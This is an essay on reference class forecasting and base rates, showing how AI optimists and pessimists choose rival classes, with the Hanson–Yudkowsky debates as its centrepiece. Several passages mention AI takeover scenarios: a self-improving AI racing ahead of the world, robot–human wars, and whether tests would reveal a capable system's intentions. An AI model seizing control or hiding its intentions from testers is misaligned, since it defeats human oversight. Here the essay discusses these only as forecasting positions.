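# Reference class tennis: how AI optimists and pessimists choose their base rates

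## Base rates, reference classes and the problem of choosing one

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Insurers use base rates to price policies, and doctors use them to judge what a positive test means. In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), people on every side use them to argue about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. No such catastrophe has happened, so any base rate for it has to come from events that resemble it in some respect, and people disagree about which events those are.

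An invented exchange will show the trouble. An AI optimist, someone who thinks an AI-caused catastrophe unlikely, points out that people have forecast ruin from nuclear reactors, from genetic engineering and from the date bug that many feared would stop the world's computers on 1 January 2000, and that civilisation is still here. An AI pessimist, someone who thinks such a catastrophe likely enough to be a leading concern, replies that the Neanderthals are not still here, and that species which meet a more capable rival tend to lose. The optimist says that Neanderthals did not design *Homo sapiens*, test it and sell it by subscription. The pessimist says that no reactor ever made a plan. (The two labels are conveniences, and some of the people they cover would refuse them.)

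Both records are real, and both objections have some merit. Writers on forecasting call it reference class tennis when each side answers the other's reference class with a different one that supports its own conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a well-known debate of this kind.

Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, without considering the details of the present one. Taking the inside view means forecasting from an understanding of how the particular case works. To estimate how long a kitchen renovation will take, someone could use the builder's schedule (the inside view) or ask five neighbours how long theirs took (the outside view). People also use the terms more loosely. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists other contrasts they can refer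 to, such as a person's own reasoning versus a view that also considers other people's conclusions. Some writers would drop both terms for that reason. Arguments about base rates use the terms in the narrow forecasting sense.

### The outside view at its best

The standard illustration is a story the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells about his own mistake. In 1976 he was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum in judgement and decision-making (Kahneman and Lovallo 1993, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*). After about a year he asked everyone to write down how many months the team needed to produce a complete draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, how long other teams that had tried to build a curriculum where none existed had taken from a comparable stage. The expert answered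 that about 40% of them had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He added that the present team was, if anything, slightly below average. The team dropped the subject and carried on, and finished about eight years later. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, adds that hardly anyone used the result.

The expert knew all these facts when he wrote down his own estimate, but he did not think to use them as a base rate. His estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's.

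One story proves little, especially when it is remembered because it came out so neatly and its statistics are one man's recollection. Experiments are stronger evidence. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take, even while knowing that most similar tasks have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's, and that they based their forecasts on plans and paid little attention to relevant past experience. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) summarises one set of these experiments, in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their honours theses. Although they were asked towards the end of the year, 70% finished later than they had predicted. The average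 thesis took 55 days, 22 more than predicted.

A later study by the same three psychologists, on Christmas shopping, isolates the effect of detail. They asked one group to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their shopping, and this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group gave only a finishing date, on average four days before. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas, according to the essay *Planning Fallacy*, so detailed planning made the forecast worse without making people finish earlier. The study is slightly awkward evidence for the outside view, though, because the group with the better forecast had not consulted any record, only planned in less detail. Another result supports the outside view better. Students who expected to finish their assignments ten days before the deadline finished one day before, which is also when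 they said they had finished similar work in the past.

People may leave out a figure they already know partly because single cases are vivid and frequencies are dull. *The outside view*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan (2004) in which people chose a treatment for a fictitious disease. The participants knew each treatment's success rate and also read a story about one patient. When the treatment had a 90% success rate, 90% of participants chose it after a happy story and only 39% after one that was not happy. When the success rate was 30%, 78% chose it after a happy story and 7% after an unhappy one. The chapter also cites Lovallo and colleagues (2012), who found that the outside view did better in private-equity decisions than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. The optimist and the pessimist in the exchange above both argued from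 a few such analogies.

The evidence for the outside view is good, but it comes from a setting where the students had written many similar assignments, everybody could agree on what counted as a similar case, the errors ran in a known direction, and the results came within weeks or months. None of these conditions holds for a forecast about advanced AI, and the experiments don't show how well the method works without them.

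### Flyvbjerg's procedure

Flyvbjerg turned the lesson of the curriculum story into a method for large construction projects, which he calls reference class forecasting. The planner identifies a class of similar past projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. The planner does not try to foresee particular strikes, floods or redesigns, because the overruns of past projects already include the effects of such events. In Flyvbjerg's data, costs had exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, so a planner with a £100 million estimate for a railway should expect it to cost about £145 million, based on the average alone. The UK Department for Transport and the Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects in the summer of 2004, and the American Planning Association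 endorsed it the following year.

What the planner knows about the project itself can still enter, as a correction. Lovallo and Kahneman (2003), whose article *The outside view* quotes at length, take a studio executive who expects a film to make $95 million when comparable films have averaged $40 million. The executive should move the forecast towards the average, and move it further the less reliable such forecasts have been. If the correlation between forecasts and results is 0.6, the standard calculation is 40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40), or $73 million. (The article prints $62 million, because it applies the 0.6 to the size of the correction. On that version a perfectly reliable forecaster would have to discard the forecast altogether.)

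Forecasting from a base rate requires first choosing a reference class. Flyvbjerg asks for one "broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable", and grants that the choice gets harder with new and unfamiliar technologies and that a method built on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes. Lovallo and Kahneman call the choice a matter of "both art and science", and their example shows how much it can change a forecast. A manager is planning a plant to make olefins, a family of basic petrochemicals, with a new processing technology. The obvious class is existing olefin plants, but chemical plants of any kind that were the first to use a new process may be a better one, because the newness may matter more than the product. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation study of 44 such pioneer plants. Their construction cost more than twice the initial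 estimates on average, and about half were running below 75% of design capacity a year after start-up. Either class would give the manager an outside view, but the two could lead to very different budgets.

### One case, many classes

John Venn, the logician known for the Venn diagram, observed in the 1860s that any single thing has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. An outcome may be common in some of these classes and rare in others, and the data don't determine which class to use. This is the reference class problem. Forecasters therefore have to supply a membership rule, a stated criterion for which cases belong.

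In 1935 Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science who held that probabilities are frequencies, offered a rule for choosing a reference class. He advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled" and, where two classes overlap, the cases common to both. For a 21-year-old man with tuberculosis, the class is 21-year-olds with tuberculosis.

The advice is sensible but has limits, as an example with invented numbers shows. An insurer has a year's records on 1,000 drivers and wants to estimate the chance that a new customer will crash in the coming year. The customer is 22, has taken an advanced driving course and lives in a certain district.

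| Reference class | Drivers | Crashed | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Under 25 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Under 25, with advanced training | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Under 25, with advanced training, same district | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Each row describes people more like the customer than the row above, but fewer of them. The last figure is useless because it comes from only three drivers. If the true rate among such drivers were 12%, all three would avoid a crash for the year 68% of the time, and even at a true rate of 30% they would do so about a third of the time. The 5% among trained young drivers is little better. If the course did nothing and they crashed at the same 12% as other young drivers, twenty of them would still have one crash or none about 29% of the time. The insurer therefore cannot tell whether the 5% reflects the benefit of training or a lucky year.

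So similarity favours the classes at the bottom of the table, and sample size favours those at the top. Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that if the people in the class must match the customer in every way, the class is empty. Reichenbach meant the word "reliable" to mark where to stop narrowing the class, but he gave no minimum sample size. An insurer who thinks 100 drivers are enough and 20 are not will estimate 12%, while one who accepts 20 will estimate 5% and charge a good deal less. Defenders of the rule have shown that preferring the more specific class is the best policy for a forecaster who knows the exact frequency in that class, but an insurer with data on only 20 drivers does not know it.

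The insurer also had to choose the order of the rows, and could have sorted by district or by the colour of the car first. It uses age because people have an explanation for why young drivers crash more, such as inexperience, and that explanation is part of an inside view. Roth and Tolbert accept that a theory of how the world works can justify a choice of reference class, but add that the theory must itself be tested against the data, and that several theories may fit equally well.

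In the drivers' table each class sits inside the one before it. Classes that merely overlap make matters worse. Roth and Tolbert borrow a variant of an old puzzle about gatecrashers from Bolinger (2020). Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Ten of the crowd are former boy scouts, 9 of whom paid; three are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian former boy scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% going by the crowd, 10% going by the scouts and 33% going by the Canadians. Reichenbach would send the forecaster to the Canadian scouts, but Alfred is the only one, and whether he paid is the question. (Taken literally, the puzzle's counts do settle it. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, one more than the number who paid, so somebody belongs to both groups, and that can only be Alfred. With eleven or more payers the puzzle stands.)

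### Whose problem it is

In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that a version of the problem arises on each of the leading interpretations of probability, not just the one that treats probabilities as frequencies. That includes the interpretation most people in the AI debate use, which treats the probability of catastrophe as a degree of belief. On the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, and the share changes with how one divides up the cases. On the logical interpretation, it is the support that evidence lends to a hypothesis, which changes with the evidence one counts. On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, which depends on how one describes the set-up. On the subjective interpretation, it is a degree of belief, and a subjectivist who wants those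 beliefs to match known frequencies has to say which frequencies.

People who cite Hájek's claim sometimes omit that some versions of these interpretations avoid the problem. The plainest is a subjectivism that requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. By that standard, 1% and 90% are equally good answers about AI, so long as each fits the rest of the speaker's beliefs. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anyone should let probability guide a decision.

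He also split the problem into two questions, what probabilities are and which of them a person should act on, and thought he could answer the first. He argued that a crash has no probability on its own, only probabilities given certain conditions. It has one given that the driver is under 25, another given that the driver is under 25 and has had training, and so on, and all of them can be correct together. Similarly, disaster could have one true probability given a feared new technology and another given a more capable rival, and the optimist and the pessimist would not be contradicting each other. Hájek conceded that the second question remains.

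Later work has mostly accepted the concession. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), a reply to the philosopher Fuller, agrees with Hájek that reading probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't remove the problem, which becomes the question of which objective considerations ought to constrain those beliefs. Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful, though only for people who make a great many forecasts. Suppose two statistical models predict, for thousands of patients, the chance of returning to hospital within twelve weeks. Both look accurate overall, but they differ widely on some sizeable group of patients, with one predicting 10%, for instance, and the other 40%. That group is itself a reference class, so the hospital can count how many of its members came back, correct whichever model was wrong, and repeat. Two models that stay equally well supported therefore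 cannot keep disagreeing much about many patients. Roth and Tolbert say the problem remains for any single patient.

The arrival of advanced AI looks much more like the case of the one patient. There is no large set of disputed cases in which to count outcomes, and the remedies people have proposed for one-off questions, such as spreading weight over several reference classes, require judgement.

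### When the count is zero

The choice of class matters more for AI than it did for the drivers, because the outcome has never occurred in the classes that optimists favour. Using the raw frequency of zero as the probability would imply that the outcome is impossible, which few people believe, so a forecaster needs another way to estimate a probability from a record with no occurrences.

A common way is to start with a spread of belief over the unknown rate and update it on the record. One standard starting point is the distribution that statisticians write as Beta(0.5, 0.5), also known as the Jeffreys prior, which favours no particular rate strongly and leans a little towards the extremes. If the event has then occurred *k* times in *n* cases, the updated distribution is Beta(*k* + 0.5, *n* − *k* + 0.5), and its average, which serves as the probability for the next case, is

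(*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1).

This has the same effect as adding one imaginary case in which the event half happened. The extra case hardly matters when there is plenty of data, so 50 crashes among 1,000 drivers still come to 5.0%, but it matters a great deal in a small sample. The three trained drivers from one district, none of whom crashed, now have an estimated crash rate of 0.5/4, or 12.5%, almost the same as the rate for young drivers in general.

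When *k* is zero, the formula reduces to 0.5/(*n* + 1), so the estimate depends only on how many cases the forecaster counts. If an optimist lists 9 technologies that scientists seriously feared might end civilisation, none of which did, the estimate for the next one is 5%. If the list includes every invention that caused a public alarm, say 49 of them, the estimate falls to 1%. If it includes 499 major inventions of any kind, the estimate falls to 0.1%. The history is the same each time and no one has learned anything new about AI, yet the estimate has dropped fiftyfold. Changing the starting distribution has much less effect. Laplace's older rule, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), roughly doubles each figure.

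The formula also assumes that the cases are separate draws from one process, so a forecaster who lists the steam engine, the steamship and the steam locomotive as three cases has tripled the count without tripling the evidence. The choice of unit can also mislead. Eighty years of nuclear weapons without a civilisation-ending war count as one case if the unit is the eighty-year period, which gives an estimate of 25%, and as eighty cases if the unit is the year, which gives 0.6%. The two figures are closer than they look, because the yearly one comes to about 29% over another eighty years. The mistake is to count by the year and then quote the result as the risk from the whole technology.

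Pessimists use the same formula. If a pessimist lists four encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one, and the less capable one lost every time, the formula gives a 4.5/5, or 90%, chance that it will lose the fifth. An optimist who lists four false alarms gets a 0.5/5, or 10%, chance that the fifth alarm is real. The 80-point gap comes entirely from the rules for choosing the cases on each list, and neither speaker in the opening exchange stated their rule.

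## Reference class tennis: where the term comes from and what it describes

Hanson and Yudkowsky were already arguing about outside views of AI in October 2005, four years before the phrase "reference class tennis" appears. They were writing on extropy-chat, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, in a thread that had turned to Kahneman and Lovallo's paper with the curriculum story. Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote that no past situation was similar enough to allow an outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought an outside view needed data that were close to independent and identically distributed, like repeated rolls of the same die. He said analogies did not count, and that people tended to pick them after deciding what the answer ought to be.

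Hanson answered that the paper set no such condition, and he proposed a reference class of all the occasions on which somebody predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it. He suggested counting how often the event happened and how long it took, then running a regression to control for other features of the predictions. This was clever, because claiming that AI has no reference class would put a prediction about AI in this one.

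Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that a forecaster cannot do this. Someone who has already posed the question, and may have an answer in mind, will have a good idea of what a class contains before proposing it. He asked why the class should not be predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose name, like Hanson's, ends in N. He also objected that nobody could look up the members of Hanson's class. Someone would have to decide case by case what belonged, and would more easily remember the successes or the failures depending on which they wanted to find. The curriculum expert's class had worked because it was obvious. By this account, people have an outside view when they can open a statistical paper, or ask an expert, and learn what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

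He declined to say what makes a class obvious because he thought a list of criteria would only give people more ways to cheat. That leaves the matter to common sense, which is a problem when the two people in a dispute differ on what common sense says.

Hanson (2005) answered two and a half hours later in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people will treat important decisions as unique even when they have the information for an outside view. He said that any dataset can be analysed by setting up a family of models, giving each a starting probability and revising those probabilities on the evidence by Bayes's rule. He agreed that leaving out items because one knows which way they would push the result may bias it, but he thought inside views fail so often that a rough outside view will usually beat them. As support he mentioned simple linear models,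 which add up a few weighted factors and often do better than expert intuition.

The two men were partly addressing different questions. Hanson was describing how to use a list of cases, and Yudkowsky was worried about how people draw up the list. Bayes's rule can't fix a badly chosen list. The choice of cases also explains why the estimate fell fiftyfold when the forecaster counted more inventions.

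### Hanson's growth modes

By 2008 Hanson had a more substantial class to offer. He argued that growth on Earth has gone through a few long eras, each with a fairly steady doubling time, and that short, abrupt transitions separate them. These are the figures that Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, attributed to him, with the speed-ups worked out from them:

| Era | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up on the era before |
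|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains, from 550 million BC | Brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunters, from 2 million BC | Human population | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farmers, from 4700 BC | Farming population | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industry, from about 1730 | World economy | 58 years, falling to 15 | about 57 times (at 15 years) |

Hanson put the argument to a general audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), using rounder numbers. He used "singularity" to mean an overwhelming departure from earlier trends. An economy has so many parts that improving one barely changes the total, and world output grew fairly steadily between 1950 and 2003, with no single technology affecting it much. Over a much longer span, however, growth has suddenly become 60 to 250 times faster on a few occasions, and each change took much less time than the economy had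 previously needed to double. Hanson thought it would be foolish to be confident that the pattern would continue, and also pretty foolish to ignore it. If it did continue, he wrote, the world economy's doubling time would soon fall to between a week and a month. Yudkowsky reported the extrapolated doubling time as one to two weeks.

Neither range follows from the speed-ups in the article. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. A doubling time of one to two weeks would need a speed-up of roughly 400 to 800 times, which is more than any in the table. The correction matters little to the argument, since an economy that doubled every three months would still grow sixteenfold in a year.

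Hanson's forecast of when the next transition would come depended more heavily on which earlier period of growth in his table he compared the present with. The hunting economy doubled nine times before farming took over, and the farming economy seven times before industry did. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times, so by that comparison a transition was overdue. Brain size doubled sixteen times before humans appeared, and by that comparison Hanson expected the next transition around 2075.

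Hanson then asked what could cause such a jump. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he looked for something that would replace human labour. He favoured software that copies the workings of a particular human brain. He thought wars between robots and humans were possible, but unlikely if the robots were well integrated into the economy. So his class of past transitions led him to expect enormous change without a takeover.

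Yudkowsky expected a takeover, or at least the means for one. He thought an AI able to improve its own design would get better at improving itself, and a single system might pull far ahead of everyone else in a short time. He and Hanson debated this on a shared blog in late 2008, in a series of posts they later published as a book. Both expected growth to become very fast, but they disagreed about whether it would happen in one place or across the whole economy. Besides extending growth curves, Hanson made an argument about mechanism. His post of 12 November 2008 considered how tools help to improve other tools, and how a set of tools occasionally falls into conditions that favour rapid mutual improvement.

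Yudkowsky called his own method the weak inside view. He held that when the underlying causes change drastically, past statistics stop being a guide, and the best anyone can do is reason about the causes and predict the broad direction of what follows, without dates or quantities. In the comments on his post *The Weak Inside View*, a reader named Russell defended trend lines. Russell argued that computing power had doubled every 18 to 24 months, and that people who planned on that basis had done well, while those who planned on a theory of why it would speed up or slow down had done badly. Yudkowsky replied that he knew of no systematic way to resolve such a disagreement.

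### The phrase

A year later a contributor to LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded, ran into the same difficulty despite being a strong believer in outside views. In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, the contributor, who wrote as taw (2009), took Hanson's idea that mainstream scientists are usually right and contrarians usually wrong, and applied it to climate change. If climate scientists belong with mainstream science, their critics are probably mistaken. If they belong with highly politicised science, the chance that they are badly wrong is far higher. If they belong with scientific prophets of doom, they are almost certainly wrong, on taw's reading of that record. taw ended by asking whether this made the method unusable, and wrote that the difficulty goes away if people agree on the classes in advance, as they can when they forecast the cost of public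 projects.

Yudkowsky commented underneath that a remarkable number of disputes between would-be rationalists "end in a game of reference class tennis". This is the earliest known use of the term, though it may not be the first. He explained the game charitably. People's beliefs come partly from intuition, which they cannot inspect, so when they try to convey a belief they point to cases that look similar to them, or to the examples from which they learned to recognise such cases. In 2005 he had stressed the bias of someone who already wants a particular answer. His 2009 explanation implies that two people without that bias could also end up playing, because each has learned from different examples.

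His remedy was to stop comparing the thing with others and look at the causes at work inside it. A reader called CronoDAS objected that this often takes too much work. A bright sixteen-year-old cannot check that a gold atom has 79 protons. If a well-funded group insisted on 78, the student could only judge which side was more credible, which means judging by type. Yudkowsky replied that the student should then work out whose word to trust about experimental results. That is reasonable for gold, because somebody has done the experiment. It helps less with a technology that nobody has built, where the people who claim to see the causes disagree about them.

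The other comments below *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* show how quickly reference class tennis starts. One reader imagined meeting a bear, which everyone in the exchange already knew to avoid. As a land mammal it is probably harmless, but as a carnivorous predator it probably is not. In reply, taw said that most carnivorous predators are insects or other tiny things, so that class is even safer, and that the class to worry about is animals bigger than oneself. Someone else said that the predators that trouble people are mostly not much bigger than people, and another reader brought up the hippopotamus.

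To settle the matter, Hanson proposed collecting a history of disputed topics, coding each for features such as politicisation, recording who turned out to be right, and seeing which rules of thumb the statistics support. He was willing to judge Yudkowsky's weak inside view the same way, and joked that this was an outside view of which view is more reliable. Whoever built the dataset would have to decide what counts as a topic and what counts as politicised, so some of the argument would be about those choices. But the coder could make them before seeing which side they favoured, which would address much of Yudkowsky's complaint from 2005.

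### Draws from the same barrel

The difficulty over climate scientists shook taw's confidence only briefly. In a comment, taw wrote that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view anyone can realistically expect. Another of taw's posts, *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, applied the idea to AI. It dismissed belief in a coming singularity by classing it with prophecies of a new world, which taw said had a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky observed that beliefs in a future just like the past have a success rate of zero too.

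In his full reply he asked what entitles anyone to stop collecting arguments once someone has proposed a reference class. He started with a case where stopping is right. Suppose researchers have recorded when many students expected to finish their homework and when they actually did. A new student planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early and finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. The student now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. The researchers can predict that it will be finished one day early and ignore the student's explanation of why this time will be different, because they have records of many similar explanations that proved wrong. Their prediction is like predicting the next ball drawn from a barrel after watching a great many come out.

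Yudkowsky then turned to Hanson's growth modes, four facts about the past that Hanson had paired with advice to be wary of anyone who argues that the next transition will be an exception. Yudkowsky pointed out that the evidence for this wariness came from things like homework. Nobody had shown that forecasts of self-improving AI get worse when forecasters think about how such a system would work.

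He considers an outside view legitimate only if the past cases are as similar to the new case as they are to one another, with similar forces at work in each. A comment under taw's post explains why this ought to help. When people group things by features they can see, they also tend to group them by the hidden features that determine what happens. Students who make similar plans for similar assignments probably put them off for similar reasons.

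Taken literally, though, the condition is easier to meet than Yudkowsky intended. The growth of animal brains and the growth of an industrial economy are very different. AI could differ from both as much as they differ from each other and still pass, because a class can be loose enough to admit almost anything. If anything rules out Hanson's four eras, it is the other half of the barrel picture, which requires the earlier draws to be numerous and alike enough to show what is inside. Yudkowsky himself judged that the differences in the growth argument were too large. People can also make the opposite mistake and exclude a case that belongs in the class. Kahneman and Lovallo's warning applies to this condition as much as to the stricter one of 2005, because people who have missed every deadline still find features that make the next project special.

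If he had to play, he would class self-improving AI with the origin of life and with the point at which human design took over from evolution, and would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look foolish. But he refused to rely on this argument, because people could find a class to explain any result. If one AI improves itself and races ahead of the world, they can say afterwards that this resembled the origin of life and not the invention of agriculture. If the whole economy speeds up, as Hanson predicted, they can say the reverse. If nothing much happens, they can say it resembled the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. This is a good reason to distrust explanations made after the event, but it does not show that the three classes deserve equal weight beforehand. A forecaster could still assign each a probability and check those probabilities against the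 outcome.

One commenter objected that homework was too easy an example. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that simple models generally beat experts on political questions, where the cases are much less alike. Someone replied that this result would be suspicious if somebody had built the models after the events. They added that some of the linear models known for beating medical experts use those experts' judgements about parts of the problem as inputs. If so, Hanson's evidence from 2005 partly supports having people who understand the case assess its features and a formula combine them.

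Hanson protested that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and could hardly be trying to end the conversation. Yudkowsky granted that he usually wasn't. Hanson agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, which depends on the kind of abstraction a forecaster uses. Towards the outside end, the abstractions rest on surface features that many people have found useful, such as a doubling time. Towards the inside end, they concern internal workings, and the forecaster needs longer chains of inference to get from them to a prediction. Hanson thought the important question was how well grounded the abstractions are, and he complained that Yudkowsky's were not well grounded.

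This improves the dispute, because neither side can now win by announcing which view it is taking. Yudkowsky asked how a discussion could continue once one person had said that their own abstractions were closer to the surface. He suggested removing the labels from the past events and asking how much the bare facts imply about the future one. He thought agriculture would then imply very little about self-improving AI. Hanson suggested discussing what each abstraction leaves out, how ambiguous it is, and how other people have fared when they used it. Yudkowsky would need to do this for "intelligence" and "self-improving", the abstractions he relied on, and he said he had no problem with the request put that way. Track record is still a hard question for him, because few forecasts based on those ideas could yet be checked.

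### Tool AI, and a definition

Yudkowsky gave his fullest definition of the game in a 2012 argument with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had criticised the Singularity Institute for overlooking "tool AI", a system that works out options and shows them to a user without acting on its own. Yudkowsky took him to be saying that advanced AI would surely be like other software that gives advice, such as Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. He contrasted this with his conversations with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was also more favourable than Yudkowsky to AI that only answers questions. He and Bostrom could discuss what would happen if someone built such a system in a particular way, without either of them appealing to what technology always does.

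Pressed on what he meant by tennis, Yudkowsky gave three marks:

- Many reference classes are possible, and everyone playing has a different favourite.
- The new case is obviously more unlike the members of the class than they are unlike one another, if they form a natural group at all.
- The person citing the class does so in a way that tries to shut down any reply, for instance by insisting that it always happens like that.

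He also called it "argument by Greek analogy", after the passage in Plato where Socrates reasons that because opposites come from each other, as waking comes from sleep, the living must come from the dead.

A commenter who had often agreed with Yudkowsky about outside views, and had enjoyed using the phrase, now had second thoughts, because on this definition a person has to be wrong, and behaving badly about it, to be playing at all. Karnofsky had used the phrase as a neutral description, and had said only that he and Yudkowsky differed over how best to play reference class tennis and how useful it could be. Another reader saw the phrase only as a slur on the other side's argument, but allowed that such slurs are sometimes justified. Someone joked that Yudkowsky had won at tennis by placing AI in the class of things best understood by ignoring reference classes, and somebody retorted that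 bald would then be a hair colour.

The commenter's objection is sound as far as it goes, but Yudkowsky's answer was better than his definition. He treated the marks of reference class tennis as separate questions when he applied them to Karnofsky. People plainly had different favourite reference classes. He would argue strongly that AI was too unlike Google Maps, but he called this a legitimate point of dispute. He saw only small, forgivable traces of an attempt to close the discussion.

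The definition of reference class tennis is more useful if it leaves out a person's refusal to hear objections, because people can trade rival classes politely and in good faith and still make no progress. Nobody is to blame for the subject having many candidate classes, or for a new case fitting poorly into all of them.

People can disagree about which reference class is relevant without playing reference class tennis. Suppose two planners are forecasting the cost of a railway tunnel. One wants to use Flyvbjerg's average overrun for rail, and the other wants to use his lower average for bridges and tunnels. They can ask whether the digging or the railway equipment causes most overruns, look up earlier railway tunnels, and agree on a class before either knows what figure it will produce. Either planner could turn out to be wrong. In reference class tennis, the two sides skip the question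 about causes and keep proposing other classes.

By that standard, the optimist and the pessimist who argued about reactors and Neanderthals were playing tennis for only part of their argument. They stopped when the optimist replied that Neanderthals did not design and test their rivals, a difference that might change the outcome. Another list of false alarms would have been more tennis. The pessimist can dispute the difference, for example by asking whether tests would reveal what a more capable system intends to do. But to identify it, the optimist needed some idea of how AI developers keep control of what they build. That is an inside view, the kind of reasoning that taw and Hanson trusted least.

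## Past technology scares and failed doomsday predictions

The optimist who listed reactors, genetic engineering and the date bug was using a familiar argument. It has four steps:

1. People have often predicted that a new technology would bring ruin, or that the world was about to end.
2. Those predictions failed.
3. The warning about AI is another prediction of the same kind.
4. So the warning about AI will probably fail too.

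The first step is easy to support. Socrates complained that writing would make learners forgetful, an example cited in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a 2023 study of such complaints. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes eighteenth-century alarm about novels, which critics thought addictive, and the work of Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. The second and third steps depend on which predictions the optimist has in mind.

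taw chose extreme ones. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, the 2010 post that classed belief in a singularity with prophecies of a new world, taw gave two more classes with a success rate of zero. One was promises of eternal or very long life, which taw held against cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. The other was belief in nearly all-powerful beings, good or evil.

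In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argued that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic, which he defined as a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world, society, or both. He also used the same kind of reference class as taw, arguing that belief in AI risk has all the marks of a millenarian cult, whose members expect a catastrophe to sweep the present world away. In 2026 his firm re-released a conversation about the essay, a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), and presented him as explaining why fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced.

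Few earlier warnings were, like the AI warning, about both technology and human extinction. Most doomsday prophecies had nothing to do with technology, and hardly anyone thought that new technologies such as radio would kill everybody. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. These are the optimist's best cases, since both fears were about extinction and both were groundless. But physicists dismissed them using calculations and measurements specific to each case, rather than the record of failed prophecies, and nobody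 has evidence as good for advanced AI.

### What a bad record of warnings can show

This reference class consists of claims, so its base rate measures how often people who make such claims turn out to be right. That is useful, but it is weaker evidence about the technology than the optimist needs.

Suppose one new technology in a hundred is disastrous, and the same anxious people warn about all hundred. Ninety-nine of their warnings will be wrong. An observer would be right to conclude that they cannot tell dangerous technologies from safe ones, and to ignore them. But the chance that the next technology is disastrous is still 1%, the same as if nobody had warned about it, so their bad record is no reason to think it safer.

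In the discussion below taw's post, Yudkowsky summed up the argument as a rule that, on average, nothing ever happens for the first time. He mentioned the Wright brothers, whose predecessors had all failed to fly. A reader, CronoDAS, asked whether the same reasoning would also stop people from dismissing perpetual motion machines, which nobody has ever built. Yudkowsky answered that people could tell the two apart without hindsight. CronoDAS agreed, since birds fly, and another reader pointed out that people reject perpetual motion because of well-understood physics, regardless of how many machines have failed. In 1900, then, flight and perpetual motion had the same success rate of zero, but an informed person could still have given them very different odds.

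CronoDAS still defended taw's approach, making the same point about non-experts as in the gold example and adding that cranks far outnumber people like the Wright brothers. This is a good reason for a listener who knows nothing else to start from the record, but a weaker one for someone who can examine the arguments or see that specialists take them seriously.

### Who decides what counts as a panic

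Andreessen conceded that many technologies have had bad outcomes, and that a moral panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. He also said that a moral panic is irrational by nature, because it inflates what may be a legitimate concern. On that definition, the reference class of moral panics includes only warnings that someone has already judged exaggerated, so it will contain few that came true.

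For evidence, Andreessen pointed to the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper articles about the dangers of new technology. Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, described the articles as all amusing in hindsight, which suggests they were chosen for that reason. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology, and if so, where those people were in the archive. He was objecting to how the archive and Andreessen chose their cases, though he wrote in another note that he sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone.

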